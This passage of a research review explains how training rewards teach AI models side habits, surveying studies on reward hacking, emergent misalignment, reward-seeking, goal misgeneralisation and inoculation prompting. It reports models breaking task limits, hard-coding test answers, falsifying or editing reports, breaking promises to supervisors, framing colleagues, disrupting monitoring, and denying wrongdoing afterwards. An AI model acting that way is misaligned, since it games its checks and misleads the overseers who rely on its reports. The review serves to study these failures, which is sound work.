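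Models answer questions about rule-breaking less reliably. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the UK government, gave models hacking tasks with explicit limits, and all five models in its analysis broke those limits in some runs. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that models did not consistently acknowledge this when asked and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

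Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, writes that most models "would not admit they had done anything wrong". This could mean that a model denied taking an action, or that it described the action accurately but maintained that the rules allowed it. AISI often saw the second response and thinks misunderstanding could explain some of these cases. In other runs, a model considered in its reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Misunderstanding doesn't explain those runs well, though AISI doesn't report how the models in them answered when questioned.

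### Three things called deception

People use the word "deception" for at least three kinds of behaviour, and the evidence for them differs greatly.

A confident guess is a statement the model has too little basis for, such as an invented birthday. Models make many such guesses on SimpleQA. Right-or-wrong grading alone can explain them, because guessing scores higher on average than abstaining, whatever else the model has learned.

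A false report contradicts evidence the model already has. The sixteen invented decisions were false reports, because the agent had received sixteen empty replies. Transluce's data show that false reports happen in ordinary use, but its overall figure includes unchecked claims like the one about the menu link, which are closer to guesses. A grading rule can explain false reports only if the grader rewards what the report claims and often fails to check it. Commercial developers don't publish enough about their graders to show how often that happens.

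There is much less evidence of a strategy to mislead, which means choosing words because they will give someone a false belief. Transluce's severe cases may include some examples, but they also include careless claims with bad consequences and inventions with no recorded motive. The agent with the broken tool also wrote in its private reasoning that the user had chosen each option, so it may have believed this itself. Greenblatt has not seen Anthropic's models lie in an obviously intentional way, and AISI says its "cheating" label does not necessarily imply deceptive intent.

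The grading rule can't show whether a model is planning to fool the grader, because a habit of ending with good news can earn the same reward as such a plan. Evidence that distinguishes the two has to come from the model's reasoning, its internal activity or its behaviour in new situations.

### What would a grader need to know?

If grading taught these habits, developers could also use it to reward honesty. This is easier than it sounds for factual questions, because a model gets its best expected Brier score by stating its real confidence, so the grader doesn't have to see what the model believes. The grader needs only the right answer and some estimate of how much an error would harm the user. It also helps if the model can judge its own knowledge, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models do this reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

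A grader can reward honest reports, including an admission that a task can't be solved, only if it can check what happened. Developers record every command an agent runs in training, so a grader could compare the claim "all tests pass" with the log and subtract reward if the tests failed or never ran. Transluce's judge made a similar comparison on finished sessions. Omissions were harder for the judge to catch than false statements, because it had to search the whole transcript for something that should be there. It also couldn't always tell how much a skipped test mattered without seeing the rest of the code.

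When work is hard to check, as with a research argument, the grader has no answer key or log to settle the matter. It can still reward signs of honesty, such as caveats and a section on limitations, but the model may learn to produce these signs without being honest. Greenblatt describes reports whose limitations sections mention a gap but don't make clear that the agent skipped part of the job.

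Penalising only deliberate deception would be hardest, because the grader would have to know why the model said what it said. The model's written reasoning may not reveal this, since AISI found that models often cheated without discussing it there. Developers can avoid having to judge motives by penalising every false report, but the grader can still penalise only the falsehoods it detects.

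## How far do the lessons spread beyond the rewarded tasks?

Developers reward a model on particular tasks, but each update changes parameters that the model also uses for other tasks. The model may carry over a small habit, such as a favourite word. It may also carry over a motive, such as pleasing whatever grades it, or a broader change in character, as when a model that learned to cheat on code starts to deceive or sabotage elsewhere. A stray habit is mostly a nuisance, but a bad motive or character could do harm in situations very different from training.

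### OpenAI's goblins

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign to November 2025, when users complained that the new model was overfamiliar and staff began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins in the model's responses asked colleagues to include them in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, though neither figure seemed especially alarming at the time.

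A bigger increase in goblin mentions with GPT-5.4 led staff to the cause. One of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, "Nerdy", came with a prompt telling the model to be a playful, unapologetically nerdy mentor. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. It averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The prompt could explain some of this by itself. To see whether training had added to it, OpenAI's staff compared RL outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that contained neither. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. This figure measures how consistent the preference was, not how large, but even a small preference adds up over many updates if it is consistent.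 OpenAI had meant only to reward playfulness, but a creature metaphor is an easy way to sound playful.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet goblins also became more common without the prompt, by nearly the same relative proportion. For example, if the share of Nerdy samples with a goblin had tripled from 1% to 3%, the share of ordinary samples might have roughly tripled too, from 0.01% to about 0.03%. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. This is the most likely explanation, though some other cause acting on both kinds of sample could produce the same parallel rise. A training run without the Nerdy reward would show which explanation is right, but OpenAI's account doesn't include one.

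The habit could also persist without the reward. Developers often reuse a model's own rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning. RL rewarded playful replies, some of which mentioned goblins, and made such replies more common. Some of those rollouts then went into the fine-tuning data, which taught the model to mention goblins even more. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate.

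This loop helps explain why goblin mentions continued after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. Mentions from GPT-5.4 dropped after the retirement. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures, and it filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI eventually added an instruction against mentioning goblins to Codex, its coding agent.

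A keyword search can easily find mentions of goblins, but it would not find a habit such as glossing over failed tests, which could spread in the same way, through shared parameters and recycled rollouts.

### From cheating to a bad character

Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training produces broad misbehaviour. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trace the idea to Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned models on insecure code. The models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and asserted that humans should be enslaved.

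Taylor and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on harmless reward hacks, using toy conversations in which the assistant games its grader. Many of the conversations were unrelated to computers. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary, the models then cheated on unseen tasks, including more realistic tasks and ones where the cheating was more blatant. Some, but not all, of the models also became misaligned in other ways.

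In these experiments, models imitated bad examples, so the results can't show what a reward would teach. Anthropic tested that in 2025, and models that learned to cheat in its production RL environments went on to misbehave in unrelated evaluations, according to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). Golechha and colleagues, who work at AISI, had no access to those environments or to Claude's weights, so they rebuilt the experiment with open models, using two sizes of Olmo 3, from the research institute Ai2, and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

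The models trained on difficult programming-contest problems that they could also pass by using any of three cheats. Passing the tests earned 4 points, and laying out the reasoning correctly earned 1. The researchers either described the cheats in the prompt and asked the model not to use them, or fine-tuned the model beforehand on about 70,000 invented news articles, papers and blog posts about the cheats, without mentioning the cheats in the prompt. They copied both methods from Anthropic.

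All four models learned to cheat with the prompt under most training settings. With the documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat but neither GPT-OSS model did. The researchers then ran six tests of wider misbehaviour, including whether a model would disrupt the system monitoring it and whether it would frame a colleague. The table gives the results for the Olmo models trained with documents. The overall score is the average of the six tests, so the last column can be calculated from the other two.

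| Run | Overall misalignment | Framing a colleague | Average of the other five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 2.4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 4.2% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 3.8% |

Most of the effect comes from one test, in which the model frames a colleague in 65% of runs. This is clearly misbehavior, but if the model's character had turned bad in general, the effect should be spread more evenly across the tests.

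Golechha and colleagues also repeated the RL with the cheats disabled, to separate the effect of cheating from the effect of training. Olmo 32B scored significantly higher for misalignment when it had been able to cheat. The comparison is less clear for Olmo 7B, because the version that couldn't cheat also drifted slightly towards misalignment. The documents about cheating raised the scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120b before any RL, so some of the misbehaviour didn't come from reward. Anthropic had reported no such increase in its models.

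The researchers hand-picked some transcripts of egregious behaviour, but they describe the overall result as inconsistent. The models cheated reliably and only sometimes misbehaved in other ways.

### Cheating that stayed cheating

Yudelson and Ivanov left out both the documents and the hints. They trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, with RL alone on a varied set of coding tasks that required more than a handful of different cheats. Both models found their first cheats fairly easily. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before trying one.

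The cheating carried over to new tasks, but unevenly. Both models tried to cheat more often than before on held-out tests, including *ImpossibleBench* and a chess game against Stockfish. The increases were largest on tasks that resembled the training or made the scoring fairly obvious. In a maze task, a model could have searched the files, found the reward function and noticed that it could be gamed. The models often didn't look very hard, but on the few occasions when one did search, it gamed the function successfully.

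Neither model showed signs of wider misalignment from the training. Both scored close to zero on the six misalignment tests from the Anthropic study before and after training, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted monitoring both times. The models' answers to questions about their goals and views showed no signs of wider misalignment either.

The researchers also tried to produce a bad character on purpose. Partway through training, they added a prompt calling this sort of cheating one of the clearest signs of a "broken, misaligned model", but kept rewarding it. This is the reverse of inoculation prompting. They thought a model that learned to defy a moral prohibition might learn defiance in general. The model obeyed briefly, then went back to cheating, and its scores on the misalignment tests hardly changed. However, it had already learned to cheat when the warning appeared, and it never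 mentioned the warning in its reasoning. A model that saw the warning from the first training step might have learned something different.

Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that the models learned a set of cheats that work in many settings, along with a mild preference for using them. This fits Khalifa and colleagues' finding that, after training on a number puzzle, cheating took a different form in Python exercises.

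*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) found similar spread in a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B. Each task could be completed within the stated rules, but at least one way of breaking them earned more than any permitted approach. In one task, an agent could finish more jobs by exceeding its limit on external requests. RL raised the share of runs in which the agent gained by breaking a rule on this task from 12.5% to 70.8%. Violations also increased on a version of the task with a different setting and tools.

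Shen then tried some of the trained models on other researchers' tests. One model, trained only on tasks about sharing out limited resources, was given a prediction problem from *BAITBENCH*. It left the forbidden test labels in its input data, so its error was almost zero until Shen hid them. The untrained model had removed the labels. On 25 tasks from another benchmark, a model trained on faking validation reports triggered the benchmark's cheating flag in 68% of runs, up from 32% before training. Shen chose these examples as illustrations, so they show that cheating can spread to other tasks but not how often it does.

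In one run, a trained model apparently carried over a habit of editing reports to a task where it had nothing to gain from doing so. The task involved automated software checks. The model repaired the software fully and received truthful passing reports, then rewrote those reports by hand, which the rules forbade. None of the 24 runs on this task contained a violation that Shen could certify as profitable.

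### Why the experiments disagree

| Study | Training | How the model met the cheats | Wider misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues | Fine-tuning on insecure code | No reward hacks, only insecure code to imitate | Broad |
| Taylor and colleagues | Fine-tuning on harmless hacks | Examples to imitate | In some models |
| Anthropic, 2025 | RL on the company's own coding tasks | Documents or prompt | Yes, on unrelated tests |
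| Golechha and colleagues | RL on contest problems with three cheats | Documents, prompt or both | Inconsistent, mostly on one or two tests |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | RL on varied coding tasks | Found them during RL | Essentially none |

Differences between the models can't be the whole explanation. Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned both of their models on bad examples, as Betley and colleagues had done, and both became broadly misaligned. RL on cheating didn't have that effect on the same models.

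GPT-OSS-120b allows the best comparison because it appears in both of the RL studies that used open models. Imitating bad examples made it misaligned, and the invented documents did too, to a lesser degree. But when Golechha and colleagues described the cheats in the prompt and rewarded them, the model's misalignment barely rose, and when they combined the prompt with the documents, its misalignment fell significantly. Yudelson and Ivanov's RL produced no change. In this model, text written by other people or models changed the character, but reward for the model's own cheating did not.

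In Olmo 32B, by contrast, RL with cheating did raise the score above that of the version that couldn't cheat. But the model had either trained on documents about the cheats or seen them in its prompt. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that such documents may lead a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait, possibly that of a malicious character. This fits Anthropic's view that a model infers from its own cheating what kind of character it is. A model trained on thousands of articles about reward hacking has more to base that inference on, while one that finds the same cheat by itself may treat returning the expected output as just another programming trick.

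Yudelson and Ivanov also consider whether the variety of their environments prevented the spread. A model that can always use the same three cheats might come to see itself as a cheater, while one that needs many different cheats might learn only the cheats. But Anthropic's production environments were probably at least as varied, and Anthropic reported wider misbehaviour.

Golechha and colleagues point to the penalty for straying from an earlier version of the model. With a high penalty, Olmo 32B more often cheated without mentioning it in its reasoning, and also showed less misalignment. The researchers suspect that such a model has memorised the cheat instead of reasoning about it. The penalty can't explain Yudelson and Ivanov's result, because they didn't use one. They acknowledge that their training may have been too short or badly tuned, and Kimi in particular was hard to train.

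Rewarded cheating therefore spreads fairly dependably to similar tasks, but a change in the model's character seems to require something more, most likely text from which the model learns what cheating means. Adding the documents to Yudelson and Ivanov's training, with everything else unchanged, would test this directly. The result matters for commercial models because they learn from the internet, which now contains a great deal of writing about reward hacking.

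### Cause or goal?

A model can earn reward by cheating without having a concept of reward. In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward shapes a model without becoming its goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites Turner for the point that a model can consistently act in ways that bring high reward without reasoning about the reward process or even representing the concept of reward.

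In the sorting example, the model normally never sees the reward. A habit of returning stored answers when it recognises the tests is enough for it to do so again. Similarly, GPT-5.5 could mention goblins without expecting a reward for it.

Reward-seeking means acting on what the model believes its grader will reward, even against the wishes of users or developers. It can go unnoticed in ordinary use. If the grader rewards honesty and the developers want honesty, a model that seeks only reward will be honest. The difference appears when the model believes the grader will reward something the developers don't want.

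### Giving o3 conflicting beliefs

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, created such conflicts. They took checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved partway through training, from an RL run for OpenAI's o3 that trained only for capabilities, not safety. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

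The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models responded, so the model couldn't imitate a reaction. The researchers didn't put the preferences in the prompt because models often suspect that such statements are a test. One checkpoint was asked for a random odd number, noticed a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and answered 4. When GPT-5.5 was given a similar conflict, it treated the conflict as a test and sided with the user.

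The documents also had to describe a party that disagreed with the grader. In early trials they described only one party's preference, and models generalized it to other parties. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must support EU law, and wrote comprehensions.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, defines the measure as

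$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $f$ is a feature such as comprehensions. The first term is how often the model produces $f$ when it believes that the grader $G$ wants it and the other party $D$ wants the opposite. The second is how often it does so with those beliefs reversed. A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 1, one that always follows the other party has a gap of −1, and one that ignores both has a gap of 0.

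Across 14 coding evaluations and three matters of style, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. The gap between the two sides changed comparatively little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against a fictional EU law. RL had made the model more responsive to the grader, but not to authority in general.

Style is harmless, so the team also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it couldn't finish its task without it. One copy believed the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other believed the reverse. The figures show how often each copy broke its promise.

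| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had any documents, so believing that the grader wanted the task finished made little difference. When it believed instead that the grader rewarded honesty, it nearly always kept its promise, even though it also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. Its honesty depended on the grader, so it might stop being honest if it thought that nobody was grading. A second test, about falsifying regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

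To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of GPT-OSS-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each copy had learned to please. The researchers can't rule out every way the documents might favour one party. The results apply only to the kinds of task they tested, and they don't show how the released o3 would behave, because that model had further training.

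Their definition also leaves open why a model follows the grader. It might value approval for its own sake, or seek approval so that training doesn't change some other goal. So the results don't refute Turner's argument, which is about what reward does by default. But a habit with no reference to the grader can't explain everything the late checkpoint did, because its behaviour changed when its beliefs about the grader changed.

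The pattern may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after RL with verifiable rewards. The effect did not appear. OpenAI's run was presumably much longer and its model more capable, and either difference could be the reason.

### A motive without a character

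The team also measured two reward-hacking models from Redwood Research, apparently Yudelson and Ivanov's, built on GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5. The training had raised GPT-OSS's average grader gap for comprehensions from 33 to 86 points. Kimi's gap changed far less, which fits Redwood's impression that Kimi had learned less of the hacking.

This result can be reconciled with Yudelson and Ivanov's conclusion that their models had learned a toolkit and no general drive, because the two studies tested different things. In the comprehension test, the documents had already taught the model what the grader rewarded, and it only had to comply on a coding task like those it had trained on. In the maze, it had to look for the reward function, and it seldom did. A model can readily do what it knows one grader rewards and still make little effort to find out what another rewards. If the same model was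 used in the misalignment tests, where it scored about zero, then a model can also become more inclined to satisfy the grader without becoming malicious.

A real incident is harder to interpret. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Shen describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks. A reward-seeker might do that to score well, but a model that had only learned to fetch answers from anywhere might do the same.

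### Does varied training favour reward-seeking?

Turner's argument leaves open when a model would learn to think about its grader. Several recent attempts to answer this treat RL as a kind of natural selection among traits. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to predict which behaviours will spread. Its predictions combine how common a behaviour is after supervised fine-tuning with how much advantage the reward gives it. For the reward itself, the report derives

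$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \kappa\eta\,\sigma_R$$

where $R$ is the average reward, $\sigma_R$ is the spread of rewards among attempts at the same task, and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant that depends on the training method. Reward rises quickly while some attempts do much better than others and stops rising when all score the same, as in the GRPO example. With the constant fitted on a single run, predicted and actual gains correlated at 0.79 across 318 runs.

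Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments about reward-seeking that have so far been mostly qualitative. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

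An invented example shows why. Suppose that at first 1% of a model's attempts use a trick that works in only one environment, 0.01% use the general strategy of working out what the grader checks, and the rest are honest. Each update multiplies the odds of any cheat that works in the current environment, relative to honest work, by 1.05. The developers can run 200 updates, either all in one environment or split evenly across ten, each with its own trick. The table gives the final shares of attempts in any one environment.

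| Approach | One environment | Ten environments |
|---|---|---|
| Trick for that environment | 98% | 1% |
| General strategy | 1% | 63% |
| Honest work | 1% | 36% |

With one environment, the trick and the general strategy get the same 200 updates, so the trick stays a hundred times more common. With ten, each trick gets only 20 updates and hardly spreads, while the general strategy still gets all 200. The essay *Physics of RL* studies a toy model of this question and finds that even a very rare tendency to reason about reward can win if the training is varied enough. When the variety of training and the rarity of the tendency are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between winning and losing is close to a straight line, so the variety needed grows roughly as a power of the rarity.

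This is a problem for developers because varied training is also the usual remedy for narrow habits. A model that has learned a trick for one kind of test will fail on other kinds, and training on them should correct it. Højmark and colleagues point out that this remedy may not work on a reward-seeker, which can score as well as an honest model in every new environment by working out what the grader rewards there.

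But the example generously assumes that working out what the grader checks is a single strategy, which success in any environment strengthens everywhere, and that this strategy has no downside. Yudelson and Ivanov's training was fairly varied, but their models still mostly learned separate tricks. The researchers mention that a slight penalty on length may have discouraged exploration. They also suspect that the models' limited abilities played a part, because the models didn't acquire a general drive to seek reward even though it would have earned them a good deal of reward in training.

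## Can a correct reward still teach the wrong thing?

Most of the side lessons described so far began with a reward that scored a bad output too highly, such as a hard-coded answer or a flattering reply. But models have also learned the wrong thing from outputs that any sensible grader would approve, so developers can't prevent every side lesson by grading outputs correctly.

### Cheating learned from honest solutions

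In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tried to make a model cheat by training it only on honest solutions. They used simple Python problems, each with at least one incorrect test case. One test, for example, gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. As in *ImpossibleBench*, a model could pass every test only by cheating.

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini first solved the problems under a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's request. This one told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, and warned that it would get no reward otherwise. The model cheated 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten solutions to each problem, used a judge model to filter out the cheats, and removed by hand two or three that the judge had missed. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the remaining 146 solutions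 without the system prompt, so that each one seemed to answer an ordinary request.

On new problems of the same kind, the trained model cheated significantly more often than the original model. A copy trained with the system prompt still in place cheated less than the original. The training was supervised fine-tuning, which used no numerical reward, but keeping every honest solution and discarding every cheat has much the same effect as a reward that never misjudges a solution.

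The likely cause is the reasoning that came with each solution. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned the test cases, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% contained a remark that a test was wrong. In one trace, the model considered adding a special condition to get around the incorrect tests but then wrote the correct function. Turner had expected something like this because he thinks reward strengthens whatever thinking led to the rewarded output.

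It is largely right to object that the training data were not clean, since they taught the model to think about cheating, and the researchers' own explanation is close to this. But a grader that checks only the final code would have approved every example. A stricter grader could also penalise suspicious reasoning, but that might teach the model to hide it.

A rough calculation shows how training on honest examples can increase cheating. The cheating rate is the share of problems on which a model considers cheating, multiplied by the share of those on which it goes ahead. Suppose a model considers cheating on 4% of problems and goes ahead half the time, for a cheating rate of 2%. Training on honest solutions that often mention tests might raise the first share to 30% and lower the second to 25%, for a rate of 7.5%. If a model already considers cheating on 90% of problems, the first share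 has little room to rise. If it stays at 90% while the second share falls from 50% to 25%, the cheating rate drops from 45% to 22.5%.

Results from other models are consistent with this. The same 146 solutions increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot before training. In every model, training without the system prompt led to more cheating than training with it. The solutions may also have carried a hidden signal that only a model with the same origins could pick up. That can't be the whole explanation, because the effect appeared in models other than the one that wrote the solutions, but it may have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini, where the increase was largest.

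The experiment did not test training on the code with the reasoning removed, which is an important control. If cheating still rose, the reasoning would not be the main cause. Azarbal and colleagues also tested only this task and a multiple-choice version of it. They think the mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat. The mechanism depends on generating outputs under one prompt and training on them under another. Ordinary RL uses the same prompt for both, although developers sometimes deliberately remove a prompt to make its benefits permanent.

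### One reward, two goals

A correct reward can also fail to determine which goal a model learns. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward if and only if it collected the coin, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, so the reward matched what the developers wanted. In training, though, the coin was always at the right end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when the coin was somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

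Let $R$ be 1 if the agent gets the coin and $R'$ be 1 if it reaches the right-hand end. In the training levels the agent did both or neither, so

$$R = R' \quad \text{in every training rollout}$$

and the rewards gave the agent no reason to prefer one goal to the other. Researchers call the result goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that only happened to match the intended one in training. An agent that falls into lava has failed in a different way, because it lacks skill.

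Counting how often an agent gets the coin can hide the problem, since the agent may pick it up by accident on its way to the end of the level. In *CoinRun* (2023), a normally trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have got more coins only because it was better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

Changing the levels fixed the problem without changing the reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that when the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, the agent went on to find coins anywhere in a level. The fault was therefore in the training levels rather than the reward. When the coin is always at the end, rewarding the agent for getting the coin is the same as rewarding it for reaching the end, so even a carefully defined reward can't separate the two goals.

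Language models can face the same ambiguity. For one experiment in *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, on conversations about the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In each conversation, the user proposed the correct answer, and the assistant praised the user, agreed and worked through the solution. The assistant never said anything false, but the examples fitted both "agree with the user" and "confirm correct answers", and the model learned to agree with wrong answers too.

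### The same behaviour under different instructions

Wichers and colleagues reduced this sycophancy without changing any of the assistant's responses. They used a method called inoculation prompting, adding a sentence such as "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to each training prompt and leaving it out when they tested the model. The added sentence gives the model another reason to agree, so training is less likely to make it agreeable in general. However, a change in wording as small as replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the sentence much less effective.

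In one coding experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on solutions that all hard-coded the answer to a visible test. After training with ordinary prompts, the model hard-coded answers too. When the training prompts asked for code that would work only on the visible test, the trained model hard-coded answers less often and solved more problems. With two of the four instructions they tried, it did better than it had before training, even though every solution it trained on was hard-coded. The researchers think it learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from those solutions. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to write in C#, worked much less well.

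Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) developed the method at the same time and published it under the same main title. Their simplest experiment shows how selective the method can be. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned to do both. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When they added an instruction about capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish in lower case.

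Tan and colleagues also used inoculation against emergent misalignment, in which narrow training produces broad misbehaviour. Training with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" made models that learned to write insecure code much less malicious elsewhere, though they still wrote insecure code when the prompt was removed. The same prompt worked for two other datasets that had made models misbehave, one of cheating and one of unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. It is unclear why strange musical tastes would make a model malicious, but Tan and colleagues suggest that the model interprets the data as showing ill intent, and that the prompt already accounts for that intent.

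Their proposed mechanism is that an instruction makes the training examples less surprising. Suppose a model either shows a behaviour or doesn't, with probability $p = \sigma(z)$, where $z$ is a score inside the model. Training on an example of the behaviour pushes $z$ up in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1 - p$$

If the model would show the behaviour 2% of the time, the push toward it is 0.98. If an instruction raises that to 90%, the push falls to 0.10, so the model changes much less. Consistent with this, Tan and colleagues found that a placebo prompt, worded like the effective one but not mentioning faulty code, did not prevent emergent misalignment. They also taught a model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" writes in Spanish. Prompts that relied on this invented fact worked as inoculation only after the model had learned it.

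The mechanism also implies that prompts should work better the more strongly they bring out the behaviour before training. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how strongly a prompt did this and how well it worked in four of the five cases they tested. In the fifth, Qwen-2-7B, none of the instructions made the model cheat before training, yet some protected it well. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) likewise found that prompts often failed to bring out the behaviour they described, possibly because the models refused harmful requests. Lower surprise is therefore probably only part of the explanation. A model may also learn to show the behaviour only when the instruction is present.

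Azarbal found that training on honest solutions without the system prompt produced nearly as much cheating as training on cheats with the prompt. But a prompt that encourages cheating is itself an inoculation, so the model probably learned less from the cheats than it would have under a neutral prompt.

Azarbal and others later changed prompts to reduce misbehaviour instead. Their method, recontextualisation, has a model produce outputs under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains it on those outputs paired with a prompt that permits misbehaviour. The model learns to behave well even when its instructions permit misbehaviour, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conditional misalignment*. The table compares the methods.

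| Method | Prompt when generating outputs | Prompt when training on them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solutions, prompt removed | Encourages cheating | Neutral | More cheating in models that rarely cheated |
| Inoculation in fine-tuning | Any, since the data already exist | Asks for the unwanted behaviour | Less of it under ordinary prompts |
| Inoculation in Anthropic's RL | Permits cheating | Permits cheating | Cheating remains, but wider misbehaviour falls |
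| Recontextualisation | Discourages misbehaviour | Permits misbehaviour | Model resists even when permitted |

Anthropic's result, from its own production RL environments, is the most relevant to commercial training. Dubiński and colleagues report that inoculation reduced wider misbehaviour there by 75–90%, and that Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. Training still rewarded cheating, so the change in the prompt explains the reduction.

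### When the unwanted trait returns

A model that learns to misbehave only under certain instructions might later misbehave in response to something similar. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" inoculation prompt. With no system prompt, the model seemed well behaved. But it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions under harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". These prompts did not have that effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

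Another of their experiments mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions that asked for a distinctive answer format and had answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. A model trained on this mixture called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a question used that format. The researchers then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them never or almost never called themselves Hitler without a system prompt. When the researchers restored the inoculation prompt, inoculated models called themselves Hitler nearly every time. The prompts "When roleplaying, be funny!" and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could also make them call themselves Hitler, although the second means the opposite of the training instruction. The results varied widely between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt left far fewer triggers.

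The same thing happened when the researchers mixed bad examples with good ones, as occurs by accident in real training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to their standard questions. It also behaved normally when a user wrote about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was on a fishing trip instead. Someone who didn't know about the recipes would have had little reason to test the model on fishing.

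Two features of RL seem to weaken such triggers. First, the model learns from its own outputs. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under an instruction to do so. With that instruction present, 11.6% of its answers to the misalignment questions were misaligned if it had learned from its own outputs, compared with 21.6% if it had learned from another model's. Second, the model often reasons before answering. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, 3.1% of answers under the training instruction were misaligned when the training data included the reasoning, compared with 6.3% when the researchers had removed it.

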